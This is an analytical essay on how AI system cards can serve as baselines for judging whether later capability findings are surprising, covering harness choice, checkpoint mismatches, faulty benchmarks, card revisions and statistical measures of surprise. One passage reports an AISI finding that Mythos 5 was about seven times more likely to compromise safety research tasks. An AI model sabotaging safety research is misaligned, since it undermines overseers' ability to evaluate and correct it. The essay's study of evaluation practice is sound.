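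A precautionary classification is a decision about safeguards, so later findings about the model cannot make it false. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology after the model passed the indicative thresholds on three of four tests. Astra passed one of the three, the laboratory knowledge test, only when its refusals counted as successes. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory studies with human participants might change its conclusion. If a study found that Astra gave novices no useful help, the extra safeguards would have been unnecessary, but adopting them could still have been reasonable.

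A developer can also carry precautions over from one model to the next without anyone having established what the earlier model could do. Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model reaches CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because Opus 5 is broadly more capable than models such as Sonnet 4.6, which it had "conservatively treated" the same way. This is a sensible policy, but if Sonnet 4.6 never had those capabilities, its classification is weak evidence about whether Opus 5 has them.

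A company still has reason to take precautions before it has proof, because waiting for proof could mean releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. But it could also estimate the probability that a proper trial would find the model to be High, since the precaution alone is not a record of what the company expected.

### Silence

If a developer says nothing about an ability, a later discovery has no claim to contradict. Disclosing that an ability was not tested is more useful. In red-teaming, testers try to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic says it did no dedicated chemical weapons red-teaming for Opus 5, so readers know that the absence of a chemical result does not mean the model was tested and failed. Anthropic also skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants for biology, because it did not think Opus 5 went beyond Mythos 5.

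A broad threshold claim may still cover capabilities that the evaluations did not measure. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 is below CB-2, which covers both chemical and biological weapons, although the automated evaluations Anthropic describes are all biological. A demonstration that Opus 5 could replace a leading chemical weapons specialist would contradict that conclusion without contradicting any of the measured scores.

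### How the harness changes the claim

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Scores depend on how few actions the model takes compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score on the semi-private set of games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Both results came out on 3 September 2026.

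The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

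| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a system card had reported only the Standard results, a reader would probably have thought that Astra could do somewhat better than 62.7% with more effort, but that it had real trouble with these games. The reader would also have thought that performance depended heavily on reasoning effort, and would hardly have expected 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. Yet nothing in the card would have been false, provided it named the harness.

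A card with only the Provider Adapter results would have misled readers in the opposite direction, by leading them to expect near-perfect scores from Astra at any level of effort. A customer who got 17.5% with a simpler harness might then have thought something was broken. ARC Prize explains that the Standard harness is for comparing models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. Someone judging what ordinary users might do with Astra would care more about the Provider Adapter results, since those tools are available to them.

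If a developer doesn't name the harness, the claim is ambiguous. "Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3" could mean that the model got that score in some set-up, which is true, or that it can do no better, which is false. Anthropic reported 30.16% for Opus 5 at high effort without naming a harness in the text. It did say that results at maximum effort were not yet available, so readers knew of one condition that might change the score.

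The opening of OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, caused confusion by giving the 99.9% score without naming the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many people compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, but 55 percentage points rather than 92.

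People who had followed the benchmark had some warning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, published on 29 July 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of long games, so the model repeatedly had to work out the game again.

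Someone who knew this would have expected Astra to score considerably higher than 62.7% with the same two settings, but could not have predicted exactly how much higher, since tripling 62.7% gives more than 100%. Whether 99.9% was unexpected therefore depends partly on whether the baseline is the card alone or everything the developer had published.

Stating the conditions makes a claim more precise but also harder to contradict. If a developer names the model version, harness, reasoning effort and budget, almost any outside test will differ in some way. The developer should still give these details, but could also say what it expects when they change, for example that no harness now in common use will take the model above 75%. Astra's 99.9% would have clearly contradicted that statement.

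### What reviews of these documents have found

Reed and colleagues checked how far readers can test what developers publish by comparing the chemical and biological sections of the three spring 2025 cards with STREAM, a reporting checklist they had helped write. Two of the three researchers independently assessed most of the tests, and all three then settled disagreements. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. For each of 23 criteria, they recorded the best result among the three cards. By that measure, 8 criteria were fully met, 8 were partly met, and 7 were not met. The unmet criteria include giving an example question and stating what would falsify a conclusion.

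These totals make the cards look better than they are because they combine the best parts of all three. The best-documented test in the Claude 4 card partly or fully met 11 of 23 criteria, and the best in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro card met 5 of 19. The Gemini card also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though the experts had faced a harder format on the virology test. If someone had later announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro could match experts on these tests, Google DeepMind's scores would already have implied it, but most readers would have had no way to know.

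Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish in advance the kind of evidence that would lead them to assign a higher risk level. The list would not be binding, since a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. Even a provisional list would help readers tell whether a later result undermined the company's conclusion. Their sample is small and dates from early 2025, and they thought reporting was generally becoming more detailed.

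*From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026), a larger study of a different kind of document, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that runs many models through common tests. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported (interval 33.5% to 42.8%) and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated.

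The study did not sample the system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic, which are much longer, so these percentages should not be applied to them. Whether a claim is supported is also separate from whether it can be falsified. A developer might claim without evidence that its model scores 90% on a public test, but anyone could run the test and show whether the claim was wrong. Conversely, OpenAI supported its statement that it could not rule out Critical capability, but no later test of Astra could contradict that statement.

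*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, summarises a comparison of that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers reviewed the documents and did not test the models. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results, which depended on internal software, large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to the public. They found similar practices at the other companies, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than its competitors about comparisons with other models and about test questions leaking into training data.

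The lack of reproducibility matters most when an outsider gets a lower score than the developer. The developer may have exaggerated, or the outsider may have lacked the developer's software. Simula also reports that Anthropic had added a safeguard that reduces performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider could mistake the effect of this safeguard for a limit on the model's ability.

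Simula's other main complaint is that Anthropic put reassuring headlines above worrying results. AISI had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this in the card, but Simula argues that the headline gave a better impression than the evidence justified. This result concerns propensity, but the same problem could arise with a capability. A later bad result may then contradict the headline but agree with the details, so anyone using the card as a baseline should quote both.

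### A test for readers

One way to check whether a sentence in a system card states what the developer expected is to name a result that would show it false. No test of the model could disprove "we cannot rule out Critical capability". The claim that Astra falls short of OpenAI's threshold on the gene therapy virus test would be false if Astra scored 0.600 or more under the same conditions.

A system card may also include claims that only the developer can check. Anthropic placed Opus 5 below its threshold for automated research partly because it had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's own progress. Evidence of such a doubling would contradict this, but only Anthropic has the records needed to look for it.

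## Which document, version and test count

Even a precise claim in a system card is a poor baseline if the developer published it too late, tested a different version of the model or relied on a faulty test. All three have happened with well-known models.

### Missing and late cards

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what seven developers had published about their leading models. It found no model card for xAI's Grok 3 and no safety tests in the announcement. DeepSeek's 22-page report on R1 had no content on safety tests. Google DeepMind had published a 17-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but called the release a "Preview" and put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available. A developer that delays its report this way can learn from public use of a model before it finishes describing what the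 model can do.

When the Future of Life Institute later compared eight developers, xAI had a card dated 20 August 2025 for a newer model, Grok 4. But METR had published a measurement of Grok 4 on 20 July, according to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI benchmarks, had also tested the model in July, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that xAI paid for the work. A card written after such results may be accurate, but it cannot show what xAI expected beforehand.

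Some models have no system card of their own because the developer treats them as versions of another model. On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version, without one. Mahajan and a co-author (2026) report in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that they could find no public safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro. They had noticed the problem after accidentally spending $6,000 to run biology research questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro did surprisingly well, but it had no card either, so they had no official figure to compare with theirs.

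They later added in a correction that OpenAI had done the same thing since at least o3-pro, and that Pro is probably the same underlying model with more computing power and software that picks the best of several attempts. If so, the Thinking card at least partly covers Pro. A commenter suggested that OpenAI considers any harness safe if the underlying model is safe. That is a fair argument if the model's tests allowed for a harness as good as Pro's, but OpenAI has not always relied on it. It ran its biology tests on GPT-5's Pro version as well, because the standard version was already near the High threshold and extra computing could raise some scores.

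How much Pro adds depends on the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, while GPT-5.2 scored 17% at its highest reasoning setting. On the easier tiers, OpenAI reported 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 51.7% for GPT-5.5. The standard version's card could therefore be a good baseline for Pro on some tasks but not others.

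If a model has no card, it is more honest to say that there is no baseline than to assume what the developer expected. The next step is to look for other dated evidence, such as the benchmark scores in the launch announcement or the previous model's card. For Grok 3, assuming that xAI expected nothing, or that it expected everything, would not describe what the company believed. The first assumption would make every ability unexpected, including writing a sonnet. The second would be worse, because a company that published nothing could never be wrong.

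By contrast, a law requiring developers to report serious capabilities missing from their cards should treat a developer without a card as having listed no capabilities. That developer would have to report every serious capability it found, but would have less to report if it published a card.

### Cards that describe another version

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers of the system card noticed that o1 did worse than the earlier o1-preview on some of OpenAI's own tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its preparedness tests, which cover dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well". Roon said the released model was better than the preview in every meaningful way.

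In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had published these results alongside o1 and labelled them as o1's. He asked OpenAI which parts of the card described the released model and had no substantive answer two days later. His account relies largely on posts by Roon, an OpenAI employee, and he could not tell which version some of the outside testers had used. But if Roon was right, OpenAI had rated o1 "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy based on tests of a weaker model.

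Roon argued in defence that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write cards more often, and that the preparedness tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to showcase their abilities. That purpose makes the choice of version more important, because tests of a weaker checkpoint cannot establish that a stronger model is safe.

Suppose someone had then got o1 to solve hacking challenges that the model in the card had failed. This would not contradict OpenAI's scores, which were for the earlier checkpoint. It would also reveal little about what OpenAI expected, since at least one employee knew that the final model was better. OpenAI did call its results a lower bound, but only because of what could happen in later use, such as better prompts, further fine-tuning or a new harness. A reader would not have guessed that OpenAI had already improved the model itself.

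Developers can avoid this problem by naming the version they used for each test. In its later comparison of eight developers, the Future of Life Institute recorded that four, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had run their final safety tests on the version they released. It did not record this for the other four.

### New capabilities and newly found ones

Developers also keep changing models after release, so a capability reported later may be new, added by further training. It shows that the original tests missed something only if it is newly found, meaning the released version had it all along but nobody had managed to draw it out.

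Researchers can check whether a capability is newly found or came from later training by running the original version under the conditions that produced the finding. If the original also succeeds, the capability is newly found. If only the updated version succeeds, the later training probably made the difference. Only the developer can do this check after withdrawing the original version from public use, so it should keep a copy.

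Tools and computing budgets are harder to classify because they can change what a model achieves without changing the model. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because models kept exceeding it. If an unchanged model then solved a problem for the first time, the ability was newly found, since the model could have solved it earlier with a larger budget. But it would be unfair to blame a developer for missing what an old model can do with a tool that did not exist at release.

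The Pro versions fall in between. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same model with its reasoning run in parallel. By that description, a task that only Pro can do shows a newly found ability of GPT-5.5, although customers may reasonably consider the ability itself new. Customers cannot copy Pro exactly, because OpenAI does not show them the model's reasoning. But as a commenter pointed out to Mahajan and a co-author, they may get fairly close by asking the standard model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer.

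*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that evaluation reports list what would make their results obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning, changed components or a new use. The researchers also scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on how fully each covered nine kinds of context, including the testers' access to the model. The o1 card scored 0.89, close to the average of 0.86. Listing obsolescence conditions would stop people from reading an old card as a claim about an updated model. But companies update their models often, so the conditions would also give developers an easy excuse to call a card obsolete unless someone defined "substantial".

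### When the test is wrong

A developer may test the right model on time and still get a misleading baseline if the test is faulty. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it is likely to succeed half the time. On 20 February 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, according to Blockchain News' *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new benchmark*. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the figure to 11 hours 59 minutes.

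METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the mistake. METR estimates a model's chance of completing a task as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The software had penalised large values of β, which made the curves too shallow. This lowered the estimates of h for weak models and raised them for strong ones. Correcting it cut recent results by up to 20%. Someone who had forecast 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would have thought in February that the model had exceeded the forecast by a fifth, and in March that the forecast was almost exactly right.

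Choices that nobody regards as mistakes can matter even more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Opus 4.6's time horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes without them, mainly because the model did so well on a few public machine learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably legitimate. METR also considers the figure from private tasks alone a reasonable alternative, and both figures fall within its very wide confidence interval. A baseline that uses a time horizon should therefore specify the tasks and the statistical model, so that people can't later choose whichever figure suits them.

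FrontierMath shows more clearly how a repair can change what looks surprising. The benchmark originally had 350 problems. On 12 June 2026, Epoch released a second version after finding errors in 42% of them. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The models had not changed, but their scores had:

| Model | Old Tier 4 | Repaired Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
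| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 32% |

The old score for GPT-5 Pro comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the scores on the repaired test come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. Epoch calculates both on the problems it keeps private. Tier 4 had 48 of these before the repair and 41 after it. GPT-5.2 went from 8 correct answers out of 48 (17%) to 13 out of 41 (32%). Removing seven bad problems could have raised its score only to 20%, so most of the increase must have another cause. This is presumably the corrected problems, though chance or different settings may have contributed.

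Suppose OpenAI had given the 17% score in its card for GPT-5.2, and a user later got 30% on the repaired test. The user's score would be nearly twice OpenAI's, but it wouldn't show an unexpected capability, because Epoch got 32% from the same model on the repaired test.

Repairing the test could also make a result seem unexpected. If OpenAI had predicted that GPT-5.2 would score no more than 25% on Tier 4, the prediction would have been right on the old test and wrong on the repaired one. It would be fair to say that the model could solve more research-level problems than people had thought, but much less fair to conclude that OpenAI had misjudged it, because the test's writers had made the error.

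OpenAI reported 51.7% for GPT-5.5 on the old version of FrontierMath's easier tiers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the same model about 75% on the repaired Tier 4. Anyone who ignored the versions would think GPT-5.5 did better on the harder problems. The Decoder also compared Fable 5's 88% on the repaired test with a score "below 10 percent" for the older Opus 4.5, without mentioning the repair. That comparison is still valid because Opus 4.5 scores only 5% on the repaired version.

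The best remedy is to run the original model on the repaired test. If that is impossible, one can compare results on only the unchanged problems. Claims about rankings are also more likely than claims about scores to hold after a repair. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, reports that scores rose for all the models while their order stayed broadly the same. People may also know that a test is faulty before corrected scores are available. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* records Epoch's announcement on 11 May that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The new scores came a month later, and any claim of surprise made in between should have been provisional.

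In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. The audit examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Low scores might therefore understate a model's ability, and high scores might partly reflect memory. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had used this benchmark in their 2025 cards to help judge whether models could do AI research.

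### Which version of the card to use

Developers also revise the cards themselves. Suppose a developer writes at release in March that its model will score no more than 50% on some test with any common harness. In April, after disappointing results, it lowers the limit to 40%. In June, after better ones, it raises the limit to 60%. In July, an outsider reports a new score. Whether that score is unexpected depends on which version of the card serves as the baseline:

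| Outsider's score | Version at release (50%) | Last update before the finding (60%) | Strictest version ever published (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Expected | Expected | Unexpected |
| 55% | Unexpected | Expected | Unexpected |
| 65% | Unexpected | Unexpected | Unexpected |

The developer cannot change the release version after seeing how people use the model. That version also fits what most people mean when they ask whether a company knew what it was releasing. But it preserves honest mistakes, such as the HealthBench scores for Astra that OpenAI corrected 19 days after release. A rule of using the release version therefore needs an exception for errors in running or scoring a test, though not for changes of mind about the model. The rule also works badly for a model that the developer has retrained since release, because the original card describes a version that people may no longer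 be using.

Using the last update before the finding, much as drug trials do, solves that problem and rewards developers for keeping their cards current, which EU rules require of Model Reports. But a developer could then make a surprising capability count as expected by quickly editing the card. Researchers who find a dangerous capability often warn the developer privately before publishing, which gives it time to make the edit. Even without a warning, the developer may have time, because METR says that a time-horizon measurement usually takes at least one to two weeks and that publication can come much later. The cutoff should therefore be the date the tester got the result, not the date it became public.

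Holding a developer to the strictest version of its report would stop it from escaping a bold claim by weakening it later. This might appeal to critics because Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold. But the rule punishes candour, because a company that announced a low limit, found that it was wrong and said so would still be held to it, while a company that had never given a limit would not be held to anything. The strictest claim may also come from a faulty test or concern an older version of the model. Old versions of a report are useful for showing that a developer has weakened its claims, but the strictest one is a bad general baseline.

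The release version is better for judging whether a developer understood its model at release. The last update is better for deciding whether a developer must report a finding, because a regulator mainly needs to hear what the current card leaves out. For both purposes, people need to be able to find old versions and see when the card changed. METR and Epoch already publish dated lists of changes to their measurements, and developers could do the same for their cards.

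## Defining surprise from a stated range of uncertainty

Two tests of the same model will rarely give the same score, even if the testers use the right version and a sound test, so someone has to decide how big a difference counts as a surprise. A developer could settle this at release by publishing a range for later results and the probability that a result will fall inside it.

### From a score to a range

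Suppose a system card reports that a model solved 30 of 100 tasks. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The developer could have written many other tasks of the same kind, so the model's true success rate on that kind of task may be higher or lower than 30%. A confidence interval expresses this sampling error. One standard version for success rates, the Wilson interval, runs between the two values of

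(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.30 and n = 100, the interval is about 22% to 40%. The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the developer repeated the test with many fresh sets of 100 tasks, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate.

Another team then writes 100 new tasks of the same kind, and the model solves 45. This score is outside the interval, but the interval was only an estimate of the true success rate in the developer's own set-up. The new score also has sampling error, and the new team may have used better prompts or tools. A range for the new score, called a prediction interval, has to allow for both.

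The sampling variance of a score out of 100 is 100 × p(1 − p), which is 21 for a success rate of 30%. The difference between two such scores has a variance of 21 + 21 = 42, so its standard deviation is about 6.5 points. The 95% prediction interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 6.5, or about 17 to 43. A score of 45 is still just outside this interval.

Now suppose the developer expects other people's elicitation to add 10 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The expected score rises to 40, and the sampling variance of the second test becomes 100 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 24. The elicitation gain has a variance of 8² = 64, so the total variance is 21 + 24 + 64 = 109 and the standard deviation is about 10.4. The prediction interval is 40 ± 1.96 × 10.4, or about 20 to 60, so a score of 45 falls well inside it.

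| What the 95% range allows for | Range | Is 45 inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error in the first test | 22 to 40 | No |
| Sampling error in both tests | 17 to 43 | No |
| Sampling error in both tests, and better elicitation | 20 to 60 | Yes |

More testing would do little to narrow the last range. If both teams used 10,000 tasks, the confidence interval would shrink to about 29% to 31%, but the prediction interval would still be about 24% to 56%, because most of the uncertainty is about elicitation. The developer has to estimate that uncertainty another way, for example from the gains later testers got with its previous models. If it put the standard deviation of the gain at 20 points instead of 8, the range would be 0% to about 81%, and almost no result would count as surprising.

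The calculation assumes that the second team wrote its own tasks. If the team reused the developer's 100 tasks, the two scores would differ less by chance.

The range also needs stated conditions. For example, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, in AISI's set-up and with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. A tester who uses more tokens or a different kind of task then knows that the estimate doesn't apply.

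### How to measure surprise

The simplest measure is the tail probability, the chance under the stated forecast of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. For capabilities, "extreme" usually means high. Under the forecast that allows for elicitation, a score of 45 is about half a standard deviation above the expected 40, and the chance of a score that high or higher is 32%. Under the forecast that allows only for sampling error, the chance is about 1%. If the developer had decided beforehand to call anything in the top 2.5% unexpected, the model would have to solve 61 tasks for its score to count as unexpected under the wider forecast.

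Another measure comes from information theory, which defines the information in an outcome with probability p as −log2(p) bits. An outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth carries 3. The wider forecast assigns a probability of about 3.4% to a score of exactly 45, which is 4.9 bits. The narrower one assigns it about 0.42%, or 7.9 bits. The difference of 3 bits means that the wider forecast gave the score eight times the probability.

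Information is therefore good for comparing two forecasts but misleading on its own, because any exact score is improbable when there are a hundred possible ones. Under the wider forecast, even the most likely score, 40, has a probability of only 3.8% and so carries 4.7 bits. A score of 45 carries only slightly more, and nobody should find either score surprising.

The mathematician Warren Weaver proposed a surprise index in 1948 that deals with this problem. It compares the probability of what happened with the probability that the outcome would have on average:

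index = (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²) / pᵢ

Here p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of all possible outcomes, and pᵢ is the probability of the one that occurred. A hand of thirteen cards is one of about 635 billion possible hands. It carries 39 bits of information, but its index is exactly 1 because all the hands are equally likely. A score of 45 has an index of about 0.8 under the wider forecast and 10 under the narrower one.

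The measures can disagree badly if a forecast has two peaks. Suppose a developer thinks that a new harness will either work, giving a score of around 80, or fail, giving around 30. It considers these equally likely and allows a standard deviation of 5 points in each case. The score turns out to be 55:

| | 45, allowing for sampling error | 45, also allowing for elicitation | 55, harness works or fails |
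|---|---|---|---|
| Tail probability | 1% | 32% | 50% |
| Information | 7.9 bits | 4.9 bits | 21.7 bits |
| Weaver's index | 10 | 0.8 | About 95,000 |

The 55 should astonish the developer, but its tail probability is 50% because half of the forecast probability lies above 55. The other measures correctly show the result as surprising. Still, tail probability is usually the right measure for capability reports, because the main worry is that a model can do more than its developer thought. Information and Weaver's index don't distinguish a surprisingly strong result from a surprisingly weak one. They are more useful when outcomes have no natural order, such as which of several kinds of attack a model will master first.

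All of these measures need more than a single best guess. *Think Fast*, a project on how well models perform without writing out their reasoning, gave a median forecast that the time horizon for this kind of work could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The same group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* now estimates Astra's time horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour. Progress was clearly faster than the median forecast, but we can't tell from the median alone whether the forecasters had given this result a 30% chance or a 1% chance.

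### When successes are rare

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its success rate may still be well above zero. The chance of ten failures is (1 − p)^10, where p is the success rate on each attempt. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten failures therefore don't rule out a 25% success rate at the usual 95% confidence level.

GPT-5 failed all thirty trials of each cyber range exercise in its system card. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 9.5% on its success rate for each exercise. To get the bound below 1%, OpenAI would have needed 299 failures in a row.

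Low success rates matter if attempts are easy to repeat. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 21% chance of failing thirty times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in fifty attempts. A single success after a run of failures is therefore often unsurprising, even if it is alarming.

AISI's cyber ranges show that a few successes establish little about what a model can do. The range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which succeeded in 6 of 10.

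The success rate doubled, but the Wilson intervals for the two results, 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, overlap a great deal. After seeing 3 successes in 10, someone who had considered every success rate equally likely before the first test should have given the *same* checkpoint a 14% chance of succeeding at least 6 times in another 10.

The early checkpoint also failed to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts. If the early checkpoint had failed ten times, the same reasoning would give an unchanged model about a 9% chance of at least 3 successes in the next ten attempts.

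The newer checkpoint was probably better. Part of the evidence comes from Epoch AI, which describes the April version of Mythos Preview as much stronger than the early one, which was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. If the model did improve between checkpoints, the 6 successes don't show that AISI had underestimated the version it tested first.

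Counting partial progress makes better use of a small number of attempts. The early checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. But later steps depend on earlier ones, so a single obstacle can block many steps, and ten attempts at 32 steps do not amount to 320 independent tests.

AISI expected performance to keep improving with a bigger computing budget. It didn't say by how much, so any improvement would fit that expectation, from one extra step to a perfect record.

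### Many claims at once

A system card may report dozens of scores. Suppose a developer publishes twenty well-calibrated 95% prediction intervals and the results are independent. The chance that every result falls inside its interval is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that at least one falls outside is therefore about 64%, so a critic who looks for a surprise will usually find one.

The developer could keep the chance of any miss at about 5% by publishing twenty 99.75% intervals. The range of 20 to 60 in the earlier example would then become 8 to 72, which is hardly worth publishing. It seems better to keep the 95% intervals and count the misses. The developer should expect one miss in twenty, while four or more would happen less than 2% of the time if the intervals were sound.

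Real results are not independent, however. A better harness would probably raise many scores together, so the misses would cluster. Five misses on five cyber tests might reflect one mistake about elicitation rather than five mistakes about the model.

People also choose which results to publish. If fifty teams test a model and only the one with the best score writes about it, that score will look more surprising than it is. The fair comparison is with the score expected from the best of fifty results, not from a single typical one. This is hard because the other forty-nine teams leave no record, but a developer can avoid part of the problem by forecasting the best result that anyone will publish within a year.

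### Why a wide range needs a price

A developer that wants to avoid surprises can publish ranges so wide that nothing falls outside them. Checking how often the ranges are right will not stop this. A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, about 90% of outcomes fall inside its 90% ranges. A forecaster that knows nothing could achieve this by giving a range of 0 to 100 nine times out of ten and an impossible range the tenth time. Forecasts also need to be sharp, meaning that their ranges are narrow.

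The interval score rewards both. For a range from l to u and an outcome x, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which x falls outside the range)

where α is the probability that the forecaster leaves outside the range. Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each point of width costs 1 and each point by which the outcome misses costs 20.

Suppose ten models get scores of 22, 25, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33, 36, 39 and 45, and three developers each gave one 90% range for all ten (again, these are invented figures):

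| 90% range | Outcomes inside | Cost of width | Cost of misses | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 to 32 | 3 | 40 | 700 | 740 |
| 20 to 40 | 9 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 0 to 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The range of 0 to 100 does worst, even though it contains every score. The range of 20 to 40 does best, with one miss of 5 points. It would do worse than 0 to 100 only if its misses added up to more than 40 points, for example if one model had scored above 80 and the rest had stayed inside the range.

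The penalty of 2/α makes the scoring rule proper, meaning that developers get their best expected score by publishing what they believe. If a developer raises the upper end of a 90% range by one point, the extra width adds 1 to its score, where lower is better. The change also reduces the penalty by 20 whenever the outcome is above the new limit. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance of that, the expected reduction is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which exactly offsets the extra width. It should therefore put the upper end where it thinks 5% of outcomes will be higher, and the lower end where it thinks 5% will be lower.

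Ten outcomes are too few to judge a forecaster, though. If a developer's 90% ranges contained only 70% of outcomes, the developer would still have a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten right. A useful record needs many forecasts that the developer fixed beforehand, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4. The score also deters nobody unless someone publishes it or attaches consequences to it.

### What METR's ranges would rule out

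METR publishes real ranges with its time horizons. To calculate them it uses bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate many times with randomly resampled data and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the answers. The results are very wide:

| Model | METR's range | Doublings from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75 to 350 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 3.5 |
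| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 66 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 to 40 hours | 3.0 |

The time horizons of leading models had been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, the range for GPT-5.6 Sol covers a year of progress. METR's point estimate was 11.3 hours, and a later measurement of 35 hours, about three times as much, would still be inside the range.

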